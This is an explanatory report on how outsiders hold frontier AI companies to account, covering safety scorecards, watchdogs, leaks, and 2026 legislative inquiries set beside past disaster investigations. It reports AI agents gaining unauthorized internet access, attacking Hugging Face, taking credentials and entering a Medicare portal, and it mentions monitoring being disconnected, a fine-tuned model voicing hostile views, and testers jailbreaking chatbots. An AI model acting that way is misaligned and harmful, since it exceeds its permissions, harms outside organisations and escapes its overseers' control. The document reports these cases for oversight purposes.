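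The average also fell partly because the researchers added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which scored between 14 and 32 points each. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49. But some companies did disclose less. Meta's score halved, and AI21 Labs, one of the top three, stopped disclosing the computing power and energy it used for training.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specializes in risk management, grades the companies' safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 51%, so most companies could improve a good deal by copying their competitors.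 SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

SaferAI scores only written commitments. Many of these require little of a company, because they use phrases like "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development. A company could also write an excellent framework and not follow it.

Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes a simpler count by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI. The firm looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. It found results for 31 models, or 3.6%, and only nine of those had results published by the day of release. The firm counted each size and version of a model separately, which makes the share lower than if it had counted only main models. It also warned that companies may have run tests without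 publishing the results.

All four scorecards share a weakness with the surgeons' report cards, because a company can raise its score without becoming safer.

| Scorecard | What it measures | A way to score better without becoming safer |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Experts' opinion of public evidence and survey answers | Answer the survey; publish existing policies |
| Transparency Index | How much a company discloses | Publish more about training data and computing power |
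| SaferAI | Commitments in safety frameworks | Write firmer promises |
| SemiAnalysis | Safety results for each model release | Publish results for every version |

Some of these changes would still help outsiders. Critics could hold the company to a firm promise, and other researchers could check its published results.

### Checking promises against conduct

The Midas Project, a small American nonprofit, monitors AI companies' websites for changes to their safety policies, including unannounced ones. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies pledged to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and the Midas Project tracked which of them met the deadline.

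The Midas Project made its most serious accusation in February 2026, soon after California's SB 53 took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it was treating as highly capable at hacking. The Midas Project said OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required against such a model acting on its own aims. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only when a model could also work independently for long periods.

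This dispute shows the problem with vague frameworks. SB 53 allows fines when a company violates its own framework, but as Stelling and colleagues note, nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. Only the state attorney general can sue, so the Midas Project could publish its accusation but not take OpenAI to court.

Companies can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to stop development if their models approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) put this finding in its headline, ahead of the institute's grades. The institute's reviewers could see the changes because the companies had published both versions. But several companies do not explain why they changed their frameworks, so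 outsiders have trouble telling a justified revision from a retreat.

### Testing the products

Independent researchers can discover things that the companies do not know. In February 2025 a group led by Jan Betley and Owain Evans trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then began giving hostile answers on unrelated subjects, saying for instance that AI should enslave humans. OpenAI's researchers studied the effect and published a possible explanation a few months later.

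The group could do this because OpenAI sold a service for training its models further. The service gave outsiders a limited view of training, but OpenAI could withdraw it at any time.

### Three disclosures and what followed

The quickest reversal followed a leak about employees' contracts. On May 17, 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI required departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, often worth far more than their salaries. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to the shares. Piper then published company documents that cast doubt on this, including one with his signature. Within a week of her first article, OpenAI had told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements. The Future of Life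 Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that OpenAI was the only company it assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that it had done so only after these reports.

Jeff Horwitz exposed problems with Meta's chatbots twice in 2025, by different methods. In April, while at the *Wall Street Journal*, he reported on months of test conversations in which the chatbots had engaged in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. Meta made some changes but called the tests manufactured. Horwitz moved to Reuters, and in August he published the contents of an internal Meta rulebook of more than 200 pages, which the company's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved. The rulebook allowed chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children.

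Meta confirmed that the internal document was authentic and said it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. A company can dismiss a product test as a single result that the tester manufactured, but it can't do that with a document showing what it decided. Two weeks after confirming the document, Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers, and in January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters. Meta was also facing senators and state attorneys general by then, so the leak alone can't be credited with these changes.

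Late in 2026 somebody leaked a draft federal law that Anthropic had been privately promoting. According to Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the draft would let only the commerce secretary ask for an order to stop the training of a dangerous model, and only from one court in Washington. The government would have to show that the danger was imminent, and each order would expire after 45 days. The draft would also bar states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans, hire independent evaluators or report incidents.

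Online criticism was fierce. Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defense, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, though he attributed the trouble to communication. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part limiting the states. When Wiblin wrote, the company had offered to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but not to let them halt a model themselves, which was the power Wiblin cared about most.

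In all three cases the company responded quickly to a document it could not disown. Press reports can also get a response without such a document. In September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that one of Google's Gemini models had entered three companies' systems during a test, and Google then confirmed it.

### Expertise, pay and computing

Few people understand frontier models well enough to judge a safety claim, and the companies want to hire them. The UK's AI Security Institute, which pays well for a government body, has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000 a year. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, roughly 500 times that salary. Few researchers get such offers, but a nonprofit can't match even ordinary salaries and shares at a leading company.

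The scoring groups depend on a few people. The Future of Life Institute's seven reviewers were volunteers. The 2025 Transparency Index took its team a year, and Kevin Klyman, one of its lead authors, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team says it had already settled the scores by then, and a colleague reviewed his work. Brundage and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods for people moving between companies and auditing, in either direction. That would protect auditors' independence but might make them harder to recruit.

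Projects run by one person are especially fragile. Zach Stein-Perlman ran two respected trackers, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, and the Future of Life Institute used AI Lab Watch as a source. He had not updated either tracker since September 2025, so the institute had to collect the newer research itself for its July 2026 index.

Computing costs seem to be a smaller obstacle, at least for testing finished products. In 2025 a team led from Princeton ran nine models through nine sets of agent tasks, more than 21,000 runs, for about $40,000, which a university department can afford. Investigating a large accident costs much more. METR accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models to study the July 2026 attack. No nonprofit could afford to repeat the training of a frontier model, so outsiders can't check most claims about training that way.

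### Terms of service and confidentiality agreements

Safety testers often need to get a model to do something it should refuse, but companies' terms of service usually forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards. The company's easiest response to a violation is to close the tester's account. Midjourney did this in late 2023 to Reid Southen, a film artist who was showing how readily its image generator reproduced scenes from well-known movies. He opened new accounts to continue, which a university researcher might not feel free to do.

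In March 2024 a group that included several researchers behind the Transparency Index proposed a safe harbor. Companies would promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts if the researchers tested the companies' models in good faith and followed accepted rules for disclosing what they found. An independent body would hear appeals over closed accounts. More than 100 researchers signed a letter in support.

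A criminal could claim to be a researcher, and someone who coaxes a model into explaining how to make a nerve agent may look much the same as a tester checking whether it will. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a narrower version that would protect only researchers and auditors who follow established good practice and would not excuse harm they cause. A reasonable objection is that these conditions would favor established organizations over people like Southen.

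Some companies pay outsiders who report certain flaws, and Meta's scheme covers catastrophic risks. Companies that offer these bounties permit testing, but they decide what is in scope and often whether the finder may publish. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting AI safety research from a law against bypassing digital locks. It thought the researchers' main obstacle was the companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not have changed.

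Confidentiality agreements affect employees more than outside testers. OpenAI gave up its harshest terms. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta, by contrast, has a reasonable written whistleblowing policy but has enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other ways. Employees who see this may reasonably doubt that a good policy will protect them. According to the index, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai have no clear whistleblowing channel.

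### Leaks, donors and documents

An outsider has almost no way to make an AI company hand over a document. Freedom of information laws cover government bodies, and the incident reports and quarterly summaries that companies send to California are exempt from the state's public records law under SB 53. Unlike a nuclear intervenor, a group worried about a new AI model has no application to read and no licensing case to join.

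The watchers therefore have to rely on leaks, which makes them less independent of one another than they look. The Future of Life Institute credits investigative journalists with exposing practices that companies had not disclosed. Its experts then grade those practices, and other reporters write about the grades. Based on the earlier arithmetic, ten watchers relying on the same leak probably have hardly more chance of finding an error than one. If the engineer who knows about a problem says nothing, all of them will probably miss it.

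Leaks are also uneven across companies. Much of what outsiders know about AI companies' private conduct concerns OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, whose employees talk to American reporters. Far less has leaked from DeepSeek or Mistral. This could mean that less goes wrong there, but their refusal to answer the institute's survey gives some reason for doubt. Companies also look for leakers. The *Wall Street Journal* has reported that OpenAI's recent dismissal of three safety researchers began with a leak investigation.

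Watchdog groups also depend on their donors. Much of the Future of Life Institute's wealth comes from a single 2021 gift of cryptocurrency, then worth about $665 million, from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum network. Elon Musk was an important early donor, but the institute has still given his company, xAI, a failing grade. Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook whose fortune supports many AI safety groups, was an early investor in Anthropic, which tops two of the scorecards. No evidence suggests that this link affected either score, and Anthropic's public record is longer than most of its competitors'. But a group with a single large donor might hesitate to criticize that donor's investments, and outsiders would not find out.

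News publishers also have ties to AI developers. Vox's parent company signed a licensing deal with OpenAI less than two weeks after Piper's first article. The owner of the *Wall Street Journal* has one too, and the paper has continued to publish embarrassing reports about OpenAI. These deals do not seem to have silenced either newsroom so far, though outsiders cannot know how many stories editors turned down.

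### Does fear of losing staff give small groups power?

Wiblin thinks that holding AI companies to account has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort put into it. He credits the many people inside the companies who want to do the right thing, and executives' fear that staff who conclude they work for the bad guys will leave or be hard to replace. Stelling and colleagues make a similar argument for scorecards, citing research finding that companies often respond to public evaluation when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators.

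The reversal at OpenAI is the best support for this theory. One reporter with a few documents got a company worth tens of billions of dollars to abandon its policy in a week. But that policy threatened the employees' money, so they had a stronger reason to object than they would have had over a weak safety test. Meta's case fits less well, because its staff had approved the rules about children, and the company changed them when outsiders found out.

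If the theory also applied to grades, the companies' scores should have risen. The table compares the July 2026 results with those in the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, from December 2025. The highest possible score is 4.3.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | Yes |
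| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | No |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | Yes |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | No |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | No |

Only Meta's score improved. The comparison isn't exact, because the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military work, and one reviewer was new. Scores fell by an average of 0.03 points among the five companies that answered the survey and 0.39 among the three that didn't, so missing answers may explain some of the decline. The table gives no sign that grading raised standards, though it can't show what the companies would have done without grading.

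Meta's rise in SaferAI's ratings was probably due more to a public promise with a deadline than to pressure from its earlier score. Semafor reported that between October 2024 and July 2025 Meta overtook Google DeepMind, which had previously scored twice as high. In February 2025, the deadline set in Seoul, Meta published its first framework.

The Transparency Index has the clearest evidence that scorers can get companies to reveal more. In 2024 its researchers asked companies to file reports, and every company they had also scored in 2023 published something new, covering 16.6 indicators on average. But the share of companies that agreed to file a report fell from 74% to 30% the next year, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). None of the newly contacted companies filed in 2025, and all seven that did file had also filed in 2024.

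The rankings in that index also do not support the idea that fear of losing staff is the main motive. The companies at the top, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, whose lawyers and security teams ask about data before they buy. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which compete hardest for researchers, finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank and see little to gain from a high one.

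An employee's threat to quit also depends on having somewhere better to go. A researcher disappointed with one company can join a better-behaved rival and be well paid there, but when Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened their pledges to pause, a researcher who objected could not avoid the problem by moving between them.

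## What have legislative investigations achieved, and do those of AI companies compare?

Unlike most outside watchers, legislators can force a company to hand over documents and question its executives under oath. After Three Mile Island, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, official inquiries uncovered facts that reporters had missed, and some of the inquiries led to new laws. Inquiries into AI companies have made very little use of these powers. They have relied mostly on what the companies and METR had already published, and the one that got furthest, in Australia, began because OpenAI itself had reported the problem.

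### Five tests

Five questions help to separate a serious investigation from a hearing that only makes the news:

- Did the investigators compel documents?
- Did witnesses testify under oath?
- Did the inquiry have technical staff of its own?
- Did it publish a full report?
- Did law or practice change afterward?

The oath matters a little less than it seems to, because American law also makes it a crime to lie to a congressional committee's investigators even when not under oath. But that law covers investigations that a committee has authorized, and probably doesn't cover a company's reply to a letter from a group of individual members.

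A president appoints a commission to study one accident, can fill it with experts, and dissolves it afterward. The commission can't pass laws, and it can issue subpoenas only if Congress lets it. A congressional committee has subpoena power and can write a bill, but its members are busy politicians from two parties, and the majority decides what to investigate.

### Three Mile Island and Deepwater Horizon

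Two weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, President Carter appointed a 12-member commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College. One member lived in Middletown, beside the plant. Congress gave the commission the power to issue subpoenas and administer oaths, and its staff took more than 150 formal depositions. The commission published its report at the end of October.

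The power to compel mattered because one of the most important warnings was in a supplier's files, not in the public record where a reporter or an intervenor could have found it. After the similar trouble at the Davis-Besse plant, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, wrote in February 1978 that operators needed clear instructions not to shut off the emergency cooling pumps too soon. The company did not pass this warning on to its customers. Thirteen months later the operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake.

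Carter replaced the NRC's chairman but rejected the Kemeny commission's proposal to replace the agency's five commissioners with a single administrator. The NRC tightened its requirements for training and emergency planning. Congressional committees ran their own inquiries, including one by a Senate subcommittee under Gary Hart, and in 1980 Congress made emergency planning a condition of new operating licenses. The Kemeny commission did not cause all of these changes. The NRC had its own review under way, and the utilities had begun to plan INPO before the commission reported.

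The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers and starting the largest offshore oil spill in American history. President Obama appointed a commission the next month. The House voted 420 to 1 to give it subpoena power, but the Senate never passed the bill, so the commission could not compel anyone to hand over records or testify under oath.

The Deepwater Horizon commission managed surprisingly well without subpoena power. At its staff's request, a laboratory at Chevron, a rival oil company, tested cement like the mixture Halliburton had pumped into the well and found it unstable every time. In its full report, published in January 2011, the commission blamed systemic failures in the industry and government. BP and Halliburton had good reasons to cooperate, since criminal investigators and a separate federal inquiry with subpoena power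 were also examining them.

Three days before BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, testified in June 2010, the House Energy and Commerce Committee published a letter describing five BP decisions that had saved time or money but increased risk. For example, BP had used six centralizers, devices that keep the pipe centered in the hole so that cement can fill the space around it evenly, although Halliburton had recommended 21. The letter also quoted an email in which an engineer called the project a "nightmare well" six days before the explosion. Hayward repeatedly said under oath that he had taken no part in these decisions, and the public learned much more from the emails than from his testimony.

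Congress did little with these findings. The House passed a drilling safety bill, but the Senate did not, and in 2012 the former commissioners gave Congress a D for its response. The Interior Department did more, issuing stricter drilling rules and breaking up the agency that had both collected oil revenue and policed safety, a change it had started before the commission reported.

### Boeing, from the first demand to the law

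The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure began investigating the 737 MAX soon after the plane's second crash. In early April 2019, about three weeks after that crash, the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, and Rick Larsen, who led its aviation subcommittee, asked Boeing and the FAA for their records on how the plane was approved. Boeing seems to have cooperated without a formal subpoena, but it knew the committee could issue one.

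The committee collected about 600,000 pages. Its staff interviewed about two dozen Boeing and FAA employees at length, and whistleblowers came forward. The committee held five hearings in 2019. On October 30, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, testified with relatives of the dead sitting behind him, and Boeing's board dismissed him in December.

The documents contained facts that even the *Seattle Times* had not known. In December 2019 the committee released an analysis from the weeks after the first crash, in which the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or roughly one every three years. The FAA had let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The committee also found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS in a simulator, and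 had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who represented the FAA inside the company reported undue pressure.

The committee published its final report, more than 200 pages long, in September 2020. The Democratic majority's staff wrote it, and the committee's senior Republican did not endorse it. Even so, members of both parties sponsored the bill that followed. The House passed it by voice vote in November, and President Trump signed it in late December as part of a spending package, almost 21 months after the first demand.

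Several of its provisions respond to particular findings. A manufacturer must now tell the FAA about any system that, like MCAS, can change a plane's path without a command from the pilots. The FAA approves the individual employees who act on its behalf inside the company, and can fine managers who interfere with them. Manufacturers' employees also gained whistleblower protection.

The law did not help fix the MAX, because the FAA had already approved the repaired plane in November 2020. When the law's requirement for modern cockpit alerts on planes certified after December 2022 became a problem for two unfinished versions of the MAX, Congress exempted them. Still, the MAX investigation is the best American example of legislators finding new facts about a hazardous technology and then changing the rules in response.

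All three examples are also famous. Inquiries that achieved little are easier to forget, so these cases show what an investigation can achieve but are weak evidence of what one usually achieves.

### Twenty-three questions for OpenAI

On August 10, 2026, Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and 28 other House Democrats wrote to OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face. Their letter (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) contains 23 numbered questions, many with several parts. They also asked OpenAI to publish the logs of the incident and set a deadline of August 24.

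The questions cover how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, whether the company was using the same models for other internal work, who had classified those models under its safety framework and when, and what OpenAI still did not know. They are good questions, and outsiders would have learned a great deal about internal deployment from answers to all of them.

OpenAI replied on August 31, a week late. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*, it said it was building automated ways to shut models down, would monitor its agents more closely, and had made it harder for them to reach the internet during tests. It did not include the logs. In his answer two days later, Casar (2026) complained that the company had mostly pointed to its own presentations and to reports that were already public. He listed nine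 matters it had left open, including:

- how many times its models had gained unauthorized access to the internet;
- whether anyone had disconnected monitoring during earlier tests, as Reuters had reported;
- whether OpenAI had told law enforcement or any government agency about the attack;
- what had happened to the credentials and data that the models took.

Anthropic had received a similar letter about its own incidents. According to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), Anthropic also withheld its logs and did not fully answer most of the questions. Casar gave both companies until September 15. Neither seems to have published a fuller reply. In late October, Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) reported that 20 House Democrats had sent a new letter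 asking Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on its most capable models until independent oversight existed.

The companies could ignore the deadlines because the letters had no legal force. Republicans held the House in 2026, and members of the minority cannot convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*. A committee issues subpoenas by majority vote or through its chairman, so the 29 minority members who signed could not issue one themselves. Casar's group also wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson asking for public hearings with the chief executives under oath. Johnson had met Altman in June and called the meeting very good and productive. In September he spoke of a "partnership" with AI companies, according to Gold and Wu (2026) in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus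 in Congress*.

A minority still has some tools. Rapallo (2026), a law professor at Georgetown, recommends that minority members pool their staff across committees and both chambers, work more in their districts and with the states, and look for allies in the majority. Minority members can also ask the GAO, Congress's audit office, to investigate, as Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, did. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) reports that GAO staff posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and within 12 hours got each of them to produce information that could help someone plan a terrorist attack. OpenAI objected that the test had used an older model. Hassan's request produced original technical evidence, which Casar's letters did not. But the GAO tested products that anyone can use, and would have needed the companies' consent or a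 subpoena to examine their internal work.

### Committees that could compel an answer

Members of the majority have also asked about the attack. On August 3 the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee jointly asked OpenAI for a briefing, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). Briefings are usually private and not given under oath.

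Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chaired a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, went further and opened an investigation on September 9. His six-page letter to Altman asked 16 questions and set an October 1 deadline for answers and documents. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that he relied heavily on METR's findings but also pointed out their limits. In a letter the same day, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, questioned whether OpenAI had restricted the outside audit (Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal, 2026).

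Hawley held his hearing on September 30, the day before his own deadline. He said Altman had declined an invitation (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The witnesses were METR's president, the head of Apollo Research, a former OpenAI researcher, a law professor and an executive from an industrial security firm. All were well informed, but none could speak for OpenAI. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many incidents may never become public, and nobody in the room could tell him how many there were.

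Hawley does not appear to have sought a subpoena or published any answers from OpenAI. By comparison, Muilenburg testified about seven months after the second MAX crash, when the committee already had Boeing's emails.

AI companies often send someone other than the person a committee requests. In November 2025 the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee asked Dario Amodei to testify about a Chinese cyberattack that had used Anthropic's model (Axios, *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack*, 2025). Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. A technical expert may well give better answers than a chief executive, but can't commit the company to much.

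The recent questioning of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use, came closer to a real investigation. In early December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and its general counsel, Tim Teter, appeared separately in closed sessions before leaders of two House committees who wanted to know how the company's best chips were reaching China. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) quotes lawmakers as saying that Huang often said he did not recall, and that Teter contradicted him the next day. Huang then testified publicly before a Senate committee. Questioning two insiders about the same events is a simple technique, but no committee seems to have tried it on a frontier AI developer.

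The drawback of the closed sessions is that outsiders know about them only from the lawmakers' descriptions. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, has also briefed legislators behind closed doors. They may have learned more that way than from a televised hearing, but the briefings produced no testimony that anyone else can check.

### New York and Sydney

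On October 5 the New York City Council heard from three former researchers: Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI, and Alex Turner of Google DeepMind. The Korean site OhmyNews covered their testimony in *AI 인류 장악 확률 33%"... 이조차 낙관적이라는 연구원의 증언*. Coxon said the July attack would have been "a federal felony if a human had done it". Kokotajlo quoted a current OpenAI researcher who had written that they barely looked at raw code anymore and increasingly relied on the models to understand what was going on.

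Former employees are a separate source of information that a committee working from METR's report lacks, though their knowledge goes out of date quickly. But the council has no authority over how companies in California train their models, so the hearing could do little more than inform New Yorkers.

The Australian parliament got more from OpenAI than either the council or Congress did. On June 18, 2026, an experimental OpenAI model searching for answers during a test got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The statistics were not public, but OpenAI said the model reached no personal health records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach in August, while reviewing its training incidents after the Hugging Face attack, and told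 the government on September 10 in an email to a publicly listed address. That was 84 days after the breach and between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI learned of it.

In early September, between those two dates, Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister and did not mention the breach. OpenAI later said he had not known about it, although others in the company had. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in late September.

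On October 6 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before the parliament's joint select committee on AI in Sydney. Altman had declined to come. Kwon apologized and said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that agents had reached data on at least five federal and state government websites. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email.

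Three Mile Island, the oil spill and the plane crashes were impossible to hide, but an inquiry into an event that only the company knows about can't start until the company discloses it.

Kwon said OpenAI now tells the affected party right away, even when it doesn't fully understand what happened. In the week before the hearing, OpenAI alerted the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Since the change came before the hearing, it is better explained by the public anger that followed Albanese's announcement, and perhaps by the prospect of having to testify.

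OpenAI and Anthropic were also waiting for the government to clear large Australian data centers whose computing power they had agreed to buy, according to LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. Both told the committee that they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches. Disclosure was voluntary at the time.

The committee's Labor chair and Liberal deputy chair sent Albanese an interim letter before the final report, which was due at the end of November. They recommended independent safety audits by experts with access to the companies' systems, and compulsory reporting of incidents by set deadlines, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. The government had said it wanted to introduce a law on frontier models by the end of the year and pass it in early 2027.

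### The inquiries side by side

| Inquiry | Documents compelled? | Sworn testimony? | Own technical staff? | Full report? | Change in law or practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny commission, 1979 | Yes, Congress granted the power | Yes | Yes | Yes | NRC leadership, training and emergency planning |
| Oil spill commission, 2010 | No, by request only | Could not compel it | Yes | Yes | Supported stricter rules; little new law |
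| House committee on BP, 2010 | On request, with subpoena power available | Yes | A few investigators | No, but it published key emails | Little |
| House committee on Boeing, 2019–20 | On request, with subpoena power available | Yes | A few investigators, with help from insiders | Yes | A new certification law |
| House Democrats on OpenAI, 2026 | No | No | No | No; published letters | OpenAI described new safeguards |
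| Hawley's subcommittee on OpenAI, 2026 | Requested, apparently without a subpoena | No OpenAI witness | Relied on METR | None by early December | None visible |
| New York City Council, 2026 | No | Former employees spoke; no report of an oath | No | None known | None visible |
| Australian committee, 2026 | No sign of it | OpenAI's chief strategy officer spoke; no report of an oath | None reported | Interim letter; final report due in November | Faster notification; a law in preparation |

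The last column needs the most caution. A company may change its practice because of publicity, a regulator's inquiry or the accident itself, and the Australian example shows how easily a hearing can get credit for something that came before it. The 2026 inquiries are less than a year old, and at the same age the Boeing committee had the documents but no report or law.

None of the AI entries in the table has technical staff to match that of the two commissions. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on technical questions, in 1995. Lieu (2025), a Democratic congressman from California, proposed turning a House task force on AI into a select committee that could put witnesses under oath, hold public hearings and employ its own staff. Sworn testimony and a dedicated staff would have met two of the tests, but the House had not made the change by the end of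 2026.

### Are hearings mostly theater?

There is a strong case that congressional hearings achieve little. Each member of a House committee usually gets five minutes, so a 40-member committee can spend more than three hours on a witness without any member asking ten questions. Members want a clip for the evening news, and companies rehearse their witnesses. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) calls Hawley's investigation a mild concession to growing opposition to the AI industry and expresses doubt that it will lead to meaningful regulation. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but the record so far supports the magazine's view.

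In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful AI models, and senators praised him for asking to be regulated. Congress passed no such law. Stanciuc reports that Altman returned to Washington in June 2026 and asked Congress to fund testing instead of requiring approval for models.

The usual reply is that hearings create records that others can use. Anyone can now compare Altman's two positions, because the first is in a transcript. Perrow's theory of normal accidents grew partly out of a paper he wrote for the Kemeny commission. The FAA's estimate of 15 more crashes stayed in the agency's files until a committee released it, and lawyers, reporters and historians have used it since.

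This reply is much weaker for AI. In the Boeing case the committee obtained documents that reporters then wrote about, whereas in the OpenAI case the committees have mostly quoted information that reporters and METR obtained. Casar's letter of September 2 contains striking facts, for example that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5 and that the tests went on, but he took them from published reports. A committee that works from METR's report is unlikely to find anything that METR missed.

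The letters have some value as a public list of what OpenAI has declined to say, which a lawyer with the power to demand documents could start from. On September 29, an advocacy group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI, accusing it of breaking California's computer-access law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. If a judge lets it proceed, the group's lawyers could ask for the logs that 29 members of Congress could not get.

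### Investigating before the disaster

A disaster inquiry starts from an event that everybody agrees went wrong. Investigators have wreckage to examine, victims' families sit in the hearing room, and the main question is why it happened. Most AI inquiries concern harms that have not occurred, such as a model permanently escaping human control. A company can answer that it takes the risk seriously and is working on it, and no senator can show that this is false.

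Australia has tried both a broad inquiry into AI and one into a specific incident. In 2024 a Senate committee spent eight months on AI in general, including its effects on jobs, privacy and creative work. In its report, the committee complained of "the disappointing avoidance of this committee's questions" by the technology companies, according to TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*. The chairman compared the executives' evidence to a cheap magic trick, as ScreenHub's *'Unprecedented theft'* reports. The committee recommended a law for high-risk AI, but Australia still had none when the Medicare breach became public. Two years after the report, when OpenAI had a specific breach to explain, it sent a senior executive to Australia to apologize.

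Hawley's earlier inquiry into chatbots also started from alleged harm. In September 2025, parents told his Judiciary subcommittee what had happened to their children after the children used chatbots (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Chairman Hawley Exposes AI Chatbots for Harming Children*, 2025). Two days later, he demanded documents on chatbot policies from several companies.

But an inquiry can be thorough even when nobody has died. Nobody died at Three Mile Island at the time, and the expected health effects of the radiation were very small. The accident frightened people, showed that the experts had been wrong about what could happen, and led to the best investigation of the group. The July 2026 attack was similar in that it did limited damage and surprised the people in charge. President Trump could have appointed a commission of engineers with subpoena power to study it, but he chose a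 voluntary accord with the companies.

Investigating only after an accident means that somebody has to suffer it first. It also distorts the findings, because investigators who know the outcome can easily pick out the one memo that predicted it and overlook the hundred that predicted something else. Investigating a near miss avoids the first problem, and partly avoids the second if investigators also ask what would have gone wrong with a little less luck.

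### What could change in January 2027

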